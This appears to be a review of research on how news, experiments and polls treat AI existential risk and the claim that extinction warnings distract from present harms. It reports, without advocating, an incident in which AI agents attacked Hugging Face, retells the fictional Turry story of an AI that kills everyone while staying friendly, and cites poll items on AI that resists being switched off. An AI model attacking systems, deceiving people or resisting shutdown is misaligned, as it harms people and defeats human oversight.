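João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found journalists presenting AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain, rather than showing plain enthusiasm or plain alarm. Journalists at all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that presenting AI's impact as unavoidable serves the big technology companies,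 because readers who think a technology is coming anyway have little reason to oppose it. Many AI safety advocates would agree with him, since a call for a pause makes sense only if people can stop developing AI.

The counts also bear on one part of the distraction hypothesis, which claims that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms. In the 27-country sample, privacy and discrimination each appeared in at least 13 per cent of the articles about harms, nearly twice the share for existential risk, so extinction had not crowded them out of the coverage. AI's environmental harm, however, received far less coverage than extinction. Nobody can tell from these figures what reporters would have covered if the warnings had never been made. The figures also don't measure readers' concern, which researchers have to test by experiment.

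### Tone and accuracy

Coders cannot judge an article's accuracy by how alarming it sounds. When experts dispute a forecast, coders can check whether the article states the argument, gives its premises, and reports which experts disagree and why, but they cannot mark the conclusion right or wrong.

One hypothetical article about Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that experts expect AI to kill everyone. Another attributes the prediction to Yudkowsky and Soares, says that it assumes AI is built with present techniques, gives their reasons, and explains why other researchers disagree. The second article is far more accurate, but Allaham and colleagues' method would put both in the existential category. A program that measures tone might well score the second as more negative because it spends longer on the subject.

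None of these studies reports how often articles meet this standard. Nguyen and Hekman measured how often certain subjects and risks came up and in what tone, and Allaham and colleagues measured how often different harms appeared. The studies by Zai and colleagues and by Vicsek and colleagues looked at who was speaking, which helps to show whether a reporter looked beyond the company, though an article can include many speakers without any of them giving a reason.

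Chuan and colleagues had coders rate, on a three-point scale, how specifically each article discussed the risks and benefits it mentioned. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher on average than any of the benefits. Threats to human existence, runaway technology and unforeseeable dangers scored low. Newspaper readers before 2018 were therefore likely to learn that AI might endanger humanity without learning how. Chuan and colleagues found similar vagueness about ethics, which many reporters raised only as a general question in the headline, introduction or final paragraph.

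This is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Some of the vagueness comes from the subject, since reporters can interview workers who have lost their jobs but not the victims of an extinction that hasn't happened. Detail also doesn't guarantee that an argument is sound. Tim Urban's story about Turry, the program that kills everyone and goes on writing friendly notes, is very specific, but a newspaper that retold it without Bostrom's reasoning would have given readers only a strange plot.

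Reading fewer articles more closely can reveal more about the reasoning in them. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) examines how British news articles presented AI as an existential risk, whose views they promoted and whose they left out. This approach could show exactly where a story leaves out part of an argument. But Horváthová chose articles from significant moments in the debate, so they can't show what coverage was typically like. She also analysed them using theories about how societies create myths around technology, and a researcher who started from Good's or Bostrom's arguments would probably have noticed different omissions.

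The evidence also leaves out pictures. The large studies analysed text, so they would have treated a careful article under a picture of a metal skeleton like any other careful article. AI researchers have complained about "killer robot" coverage for years, and Nielsen mentions articles that carry a still from one of the Terminator films, but he gives no count.

A small study could fill much of this gap. It could start with the roughly 1,180 articles that GPT-4o placed in the existential category. Two coders could read a random 200 of them and record whether each article explains how AI might come to cause the harm, states the conditions, and gives a named expert's reason for disagreeing. The estimated share of articles that explain the argument would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the share in the whole group. The study would also need newer articles, because the latest in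 any of these studies date from October 2024, six months before *AI 2027* appeared and almost two years before Coxon resigned.

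## What experiments show about audiences

Experiments can show how an article changes its readers' minds. When researchers randomly choose who sees which message, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the message.

### Do warnings of extinction distract readers?

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors put the distraction hypothesis bluntly, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

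In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on individual readers. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

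Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third group saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be able to cause it, "likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how much it would matter. The February experiment used only capability, the May experiment used likelihood and impact, and the June experiment used all three.

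As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction hypothesis were true of these readers, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
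|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about three would appear significant by chance alone.

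Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in May, missed significance too narrowly to ignore. But the June experiment, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found a slight rise. Its unadjusted P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The results therefore count against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about what individual readers care about, at least just after they have read some headlines.

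Gilardi also says, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. The evidence for this is weaker, because participants rated present harms as more likely but gave both kinds of risk about the same impact. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that a person can think something less likely without being less concerned about it. The impact ratings are also hard to interpret, since the end of humanity ought to matter far more than misinformation.

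The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, admitting he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year before the article appeared.

### Front pages, budgets and bills

A survey participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but an editor has only one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a legislature has time for only a few bills. Any of them could neglect discrimination in favour of extinction even if no member of the public had become less worried about discrimination, a possibility Hoes and Gilardi did not test.

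According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

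Narayanan thinks the institutional version has failed too. He believes AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. That is a reasonable reading of the order, but the two groups may still compete for grants or airtime.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the institutional argument's causal assumptions. One version of that argument holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that the hype then draws attention away from AI's harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people more worried about extinction. More investment also doesn't necessarily reduce attention to harm.

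A better test would force people to choose between problems. Researchers could have a random half of a group of journalists or legislators' staff read about extinction, then ask the whole group to divide a hundred hours of work among twenty public problems. It would be distraction if those who had read about extinction gave it more hours and discrimination by AI fewer than the others did, but not if the extra hours came from problems such as road repairs.

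### Nate Soares at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin of the university's physics department. Kestin raised several objections, including that language models learn from human writing and so may be well placed to understand human goals. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

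For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

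Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The median moved from the 40–60 to the 60–80 per cent range, which makes the change look much bigger because a median can jump a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already 93 per cent and rose to 96.

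The change depended heavily on how much people said they had heard about the subject before.

| Heard before | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

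People who choose to attend an event about a book with this title are not typical. When researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, without assuming that companies would be unimpeded, the median answer was 5 per cent. The Harvard audience's estimate was ten times as high before Soares spoke. There is little reason to expect the same change in a random sample of Americans, who might be easier to persuade or might stop listening.

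Self-selection limits how far the result applies to other people. The lack of a control group is a deeper problem because it leaves unclear what caused the change in this audience. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may want to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Some may have thought harder about the question the second time. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced tended to leave early, those who stayed would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

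Kestin and Soares, who acknowledge most of these limits, also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. The ratio compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers, as one might compare a loaded coin with a fair one after 29 heads in 35 tosses. Random movement up and down is therefore very unlikely, but a wish to please the speaker would give the same ratio. To separate persuasion from a wish to please, the organisers could have sent a random half of the audience to a lecture on black holes and given both halves the same surveys.

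Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between people's familiarity with the arguments and their estimates before the event, even though those who already knew the arguments should have arrived with higher estimates if learning them makes people more worried. After the event, people who had known less beforehand tended to give higher estimates. Perhaps hearing the arguments for the first time raises people's estimates more than longer acquaintance with them would justify, or newcomers who attend such a talk may be unusually worried to begin with. The experts' results can't settle the matter, because only two of the ten changed their answers.

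### Articles, videos and what remains of them later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, had run similar tests earlier. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes the first, from December 2022, in which 500 American and Dutch participants each read one article or watched one video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had a larger effect than articles. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and one reader of the results warned that its American users are unusually liberal and educated.

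Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023, and its *AI X-risk in the News* compares the effects of seven items. Yudkowsky's article in TIME had the largest effect, raising the average estimate by 11 points. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, since items from The Economist and CNN generally did better than those from Fox News. But a second TIME article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised the estimate by only about 4 points, and a Fox video did about as well as The Economist. Trust in the outlet cannot explain the gap between the two TIME articles. The content of Yudkowsky's article may explain it, though with fifty people per item, some of the gap could be chance.

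Like Kestin and Soares, the Observatory had no control group. Its results also show how quickly opinion can change for other reasons. In December, 6.9 per cent of participants named AI among three possible causes of human extinction before seeing any article or video. In April, after months of news about ChatGPT, 12.3 per cent did. The Observatory calls this growth of 178 per cent, but the correct figure is 78 per cent.

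A more recent study by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested longer texts, giving people in the United States several pages to read about AI. It mainly examined whether describing AI as thinking and deciding affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. A separate group of 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, and afterwards viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this change, which means the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not.

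The results on other questions were less dramatic. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI, the central concern of the AI safety community. Their expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed. They lost confidence in safety testing, but the wording may account for some of the fall, because the questions on testing were different after the reading and the group's answers were compared only with its own earlier ones.

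All these researchers collected answers soon after people had met the message, so they couldn't measure how long the effect lasted. Research on other subjects suggests that much of it would fade. In one set of experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system changed people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first, but by only 1.9 points months later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. If the Harvard audience's six-point change faded in the same proportion as the effect of the AI conversations, less than one point would remain. Unlike a single conversation, news coverage can keep reminding people of the subject, which might slow the fading.

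### Jobs and children instead of extinction

People can come to believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners for AI regulation should talk about jobs and children, because talk of extinction doesn't move people to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues base part of their argument on psychology. People avoid reminders of death and may dismiss messages that force them to think about it. They also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario such as *AI 2027* seem unrealistic. They engage best with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through a machine takeover. A parent can much more easily imagine a lonely child confiding in a chatbot. The researchers point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley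 Park summit of 2023, but rose in August 2025, when the press reported on a 16-year-old's suicide and his conversations with a chatbot.

The researchers also tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each participant answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly precise ranking. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last.

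This is good evidence about which of the 18 messages people preferred, but much weaker evidence that extinction messages fail, because one message would have ranked last even if all 18 would have moved people. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody counted signatures or phone calls.

The results also fit only loosely with the contrast between catastrophic and concrete harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, both harms that people suffer now. One unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so bad writing could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

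Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the psychological explanation from research in other areas and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. The Observatory's participants raised their estimates after reading about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to think about it. However, the participants may not have acted afterwards, so this result does not refute the claim about mobilisation.

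Messages about jobs also have weaknesses. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a lot about work but rarely saw job loss as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which Americans read that experts expected AI to replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Even when told that human-level AI might be only years away, they hardly changed their expectations or demanded new policies.

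*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for the psychological argument because it influenced public opinion despite its grim subject. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, the lack of a real example hindered warnings about AI more than the frightening subject did.

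In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the time, the consultancy Engagious was testing arguments for AI regulation on groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the famous names with the story of the attack, which most participants had not heard before. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer struck them as far-fetched.

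This supports the idea that an example matters more than an authority, but it was not a controlled test. Engagious made other changes to the script between the rounds, such as adding a passage that admitted how much the subject sounded like Hollywood. Its summary omits the number of participants and their scores. Many participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, so the old fiction may have helped them grasp the danger as well as making it seem silly.

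### Would the central claim disappear?

Trippenbach and colleagues still want to prevent catastrophe. They hope that anger about harm to children will lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which regulators could later use against greater dangers. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi had shown only that warnings of extinction do not reduce concern about present harms. Warnings about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction. Their experiment could test this, because one group read only about present harms, but their article concentrates on the effect of extinction warnings.

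The commenter worried mainly about remedies. Stopping the development of superintelligence would also give people time to deal with bias and unemployment. But someone who thinks bias is the real problem may pay for a clever way to remove it, and then let companies build whatever passes the test. Money and talented people could also go toward fixing bias. According to another commenter, Yudkowsky himself has complained that small modern issues derailed the effort to keep AI from killing everyone.

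How serious this is depends on what would make AI safe. If tests and audits can catch a dangerous system in time, a law meant to protect children would also reduce the risk of extinction. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control superintelligence with present methods, the same law would leave the danger in place and let politicians believe they had dealt with AI. A movement that grew out of fear for jobs might also split over halting AI development, since a halt could cause a recession.

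Engagious recommends keeping the claim about catastrophic risks but putting it later. Its preferred script starts with jobs, data centres and children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack, then describes the catastrophic risks and ends with regulation. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six included government safety tests, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", but not a halt to developing superintelligence.

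## What polls and attention records show

Pollsters have asked the public a few questions about AI for years. Their results can therefore show whether opinion changed after a burst of publicity and whether it changed back, but they can't show why.

### Hearing, believing, worrying and ranking

People can have heard that AI might cause human extinction without thinking it likely. They can also worry about it while thinking it unlikely, without ranking it above the price of food. News reports often describe awareness, belief, worry and priority all as fear.

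In September 2026, 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. YouGov measures worry by asking people how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46 per cent of American adults were concerned, 19 per cent very and 27 per cent somewhat. In the 2026 survey that Jain reported, a smaller share of voters, 27 per cent, thought extinction because of AI likely, and 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues.

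In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. That was still far above the share who think extinction likely, so the three years between these surveys don't explain the gap.

Jain also reports that 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues. Since 27 per cent thought extinction likely overall, about 2 per cent thought it likely and also ranked AI among their top issues. Roughly two thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly therefore did not say that it was likely to end humanity, and many of them were probably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

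YouGov's question is also ambiguous. One person may answer based on how likely they think the end of the human race is, and another based on how terrible it would be, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly answer "very concerned".

Naming a cause raises reported concern further. In a second poll that April, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 66 per cent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity. Anyone with that concern should also be concerned about humanity ending, so the general figure should have been at least as high. AI came fifth at 46 per cent, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that people readily call themselves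 somewhat concerned.

### Opinion from 2021 to 2026

Few polls have tracked opinion on AI comparably over many years, as Our World in Data points out. The most useful American series is in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov's question mentions extinction, which Pew's does not, but YouGov has asked it fewer times. YouGov (2023) repeated it that November, and MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024.

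| Year | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | |
| 2022 | 38% | – | ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April), 43% (November) | Open letters and extinction statement (March to May) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (November and December) | Leike's resignation (May) |
| 2025 | 50% | Higher than in March by mid-year | *AI 2027* (April), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) |
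| 2026 | 52% (June) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (September) | Hugging Face attack (July), Coxon's resignation (September) |

YouGov kept its wording but changed the questions around it. In the first April poll, 20,810 adults had just answered a question about a pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints that this might have frightened people, YouGov moved that question later in the second poll. It also asked about concern only among people who thought AI could end humanity, and polled 1,000 adult citizens instead of all adults. The total was again 46 per cent, so the order of the questions seems to have mattered little. The November 2023 sample had 1,989 adults and the 2024 sample 1,110, so a fall from 46 to 36 per cent is very unlikely to be chance. A later YouGov survey asked about "a technology", instead of AI, ending the human race, and YouGov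 reports that 41 per cent were concerned. That result doesn't belong in the series because respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

Concern about AI in daily life rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and stayed at that level for three years, while concern about extinction had fallen by 10 points by the end of 2024. The warnings of 2023 may therefore have produced a peak in worry about extinction that faded within twenty months, while a more general unease lasted. YouGov took its first American reading less than two weeks after the pause letter, so nobody knows how much lower worry was before the letter.

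Britain has an earlier baseline, since YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons about threats to human survival for six years when the share naming AI as a top threat suddenly rose by 10 points. YouGov linked the rise to the Center for AI Safety's statement and to the arrival of programs like ChatGPT, but the two came too close together for an occasional poll to separate their effects.

People's own use of chatbots is a plausible rival explanation. By August 2025, half of Americans said they used AI tools for work or study, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025). In YouGov's second April poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Age could account for much of this difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely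 as those over 64 to be concerned and probably also used the tools more. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that the most frequent users had highly positive opinions of AI, but people can like the current tools and still fear what later ones might do.

Pew's national figure stayed almost level while the parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 46 to 56 per cent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 per cent among Republicans. The changes were largest among liberal Democrats, up 18 points, and conservative Republicans, down 14. Worry about extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates became much less worried, the national share worried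 about extinction must have risen.

Party politics is a likelier explanation for the split than publicity alone, since both parties heard the warnings but did not move in the same direction. A Republican president was promoting AI, while many Democrats were campaigning against the companies that build it. The parties still differ less on extinction itself than these trends suggest. The Blaze reported that 17 per cent of each side in the Politico poll of September 2026 thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

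Public opinion of AI had also begun to worsen before the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation. The share of employed Americans who worried that AI would make their job obsolete fell from 24 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2025, then rose to 30 per cent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent between 2025 and 2026, though it was still a little higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30 it fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found that concern kept rising among younger adults, while among people aged 30 and over it rose mainly between 2021 and 2023.

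The Reuters/Ipsos question on whether AI has a negative effect on society offers the best comparison for the weeks around Coxon's thread. In August, 36 per cent said it did, compared with 39 per cent of the 1,277 respondents in the poll that ended on 20 September. If the August sample was about the same size, a difference of nearly 4 points could have arisen by chance, so Coxon's thread, the most widely seen warning in the subject's history, had at most a small immediate effect on this measure. But the question is about the harm AI is doing now, and a reader could have accepted everything Coxon wrote about the future without changing their answer.

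### The Seismic Foundation and the bottom of the list

Transformer seems to have confused two pieces of research in its article on the safety movement. The article stated that existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns "across every demographic" in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI. That result would be hard to reconcile with 73 per cent of Americans being concerned about human survival.

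Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The ranking covered AI as a whole and did not list extinction separately. Sixty per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite the survey as one of several polls in which around 60 per cent were concerned about losing control of AI. By that measure, the AI safety community's central worry was about as common as worry about jobs.

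Existential risk's last place comes from the message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran that October. Participants judged which messages, on six themes, would make them act, rather than what worried them. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This exception fits YouGov's finding that young adults worry most about AI ending humanity.

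Polls can show both high concern about AI and a low ranking for it, because people can worry about many things but rank only one first. Answer scales can also inflate the totals. For example, the headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* comes from the Politico poll and includes the 26 per cent who saw only a "moderate" risk.

People usually put other harms ahead of a machine takeover when polls let them compare dangers. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, but a larger majority worried about people using the models to harm others. The September Quinnipiac poll had the same result. When Civiqs asked people who thought AI unsafe to explain why in their own words, they mainly said that it gives inaccurate information, that criminals and others can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates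 it enough. The last reason partly overlaps with the AI safety community's concern, though most people who gave it were probably thinking of laws and companies rather than a machine that resists being switched off.

AI's low rank among public problems may be out of date, at least internationally. In 2026 the research firm Public First polled people in 15 countries, and AI ranked as a bigger concern than immigration, energy security and great-power rivalry, according to GZERO Media. At about the same time, only 6 per cent of American voters named it as a top issue. But people answer differently when asked about the world's problems than when asked about their own priorities as voters. Showing a trend would require a second Public First poll with the same wording.

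### Films as a source of belief

Most people came across the idea of dangerous AI in films or on television before they read about it in a newspaper. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In a separate survey by the investment firm Blumberg, 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. Because that question combined all three sources, the share who learned about AI from fiction could be much smaller.

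The best-known research on the stories themselves is a British survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, published in 2019. It asked people how they felt about eight common ideas of what AI will do, four hopeful and four frightening. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two of the eight produced more excitement than concern, one of them the idea that AI will make life easier. So at least two of the hopeful ideas worried people more than they pleased them. This counts against the view that a few violent films account for public unease, since people were also uneasy about a future in which AI did what its makers had promised.

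Cave and his colleagues recorded reactions to the stories but did not test where those reactions came from. Comparing people who have seen AI films with people who haven't would be difficult, because the second group is small and probably unusual in other ways, such as age or interest in technology. Films also can't easily explain sudden changes in concern about AI. That concern jumped in the first half of 2023, but the number of people who had seen *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984, did not.

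Familiarity with these films had not convinced most people that AI would end badly. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, and the most common view was that AI's effect could be good or bad depending on what happened. Fiction may have shaped what people pictured in 2023 without being the reason they believed AI was dangerous. Brauner and colleagues mention expert statements as another possible source, citing the researchers Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman. They argued in 2019, when there had been hardly any actual incidents, that public awareness of existential risk comes more from what experts say than from such incidents.

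### Searches, laws and grants after the 2023 warnings

Experiments have found little sign that warnings of extinction make individual readers care less about present harms, but the distraction hypothesis is also about what governments and foundations do. In late 2023, a writer who works in AI governance compared several public records from before and after that spring's warnings. The writer is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

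Google searches for eleven of fourteen topics were higher after the burst of coverage than between ChatGPT's release and the first warnings. The fourteen included four subjects such as algorithmic bias and copyright, five critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru, and five organisations that work on present harms. The increase could mean only that ChatGPT had made everything about AI more popular. In a statistical model meant to remove the effect of general interest in AI, ten of the fourteen estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and for AI ethics by 0.1.

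The writer singled out copyright as a possible exception to the general result, but the estimate for AI ethics also suggests a small loss of interest. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because the model assumes that nothing left out of it affected two kinds of search at once. As the writer acknowledged, a single lawsuit or product launch could easily do so. Critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings than before them.

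The policy record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of very capable systems, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections that year. At the Bletchley Park summit, however, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with those harms. That division of labour is reasonable, but a critic could fairly reply that heads of government took part in only the summit's half of it.

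Grants to three organisations that work on present harms showed no sign of a shortage. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it awarded the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On 1 November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun planning its August awards before the warnings. Three well-known organisations also can't represent the many smaller ones that might have lost funding.

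The writer later decided that the argument over distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little left to argue about. The underlying disagreement is indeed about the size of the risks, but a foundation with a fixed budget still has to choose what to fund while the experts disagree.

Evidence since then has come mainly from polls of the public. In 2025, YouGov found that worry about extinction had increased since March, and that the share of people very concerned about particular effects of AI had also risen slightly. The differences between the parties are more informative. As liberals became more worried about extinction, the share of Democrats in Pew's surveys who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 per cent in 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026. The share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose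 from about half to two thirds in a year, according to an Associated Press poll described by Common Dreams. Conservatives' worry about extinction and Republicans' expectations about jobs barely changed.

The group that became most worried about extinction also became more worried about AI's present harms. This suggests that extinction was not drawing concern away from those harms, although growing hostility to AI companies could have raised all these worries together. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low from the 2023 letters until the autumn of 2025, which suggests that the public was paying little attention to extinction to begin with.

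## How people who joined the field first heard of it

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. A poll of 2,000 adults would therefore probably not include anyone who works in the field. Even a large shift in national opinion is a poor guide to whether publicity brought in recruits, so researchers have to ask the recruits themselves.

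### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

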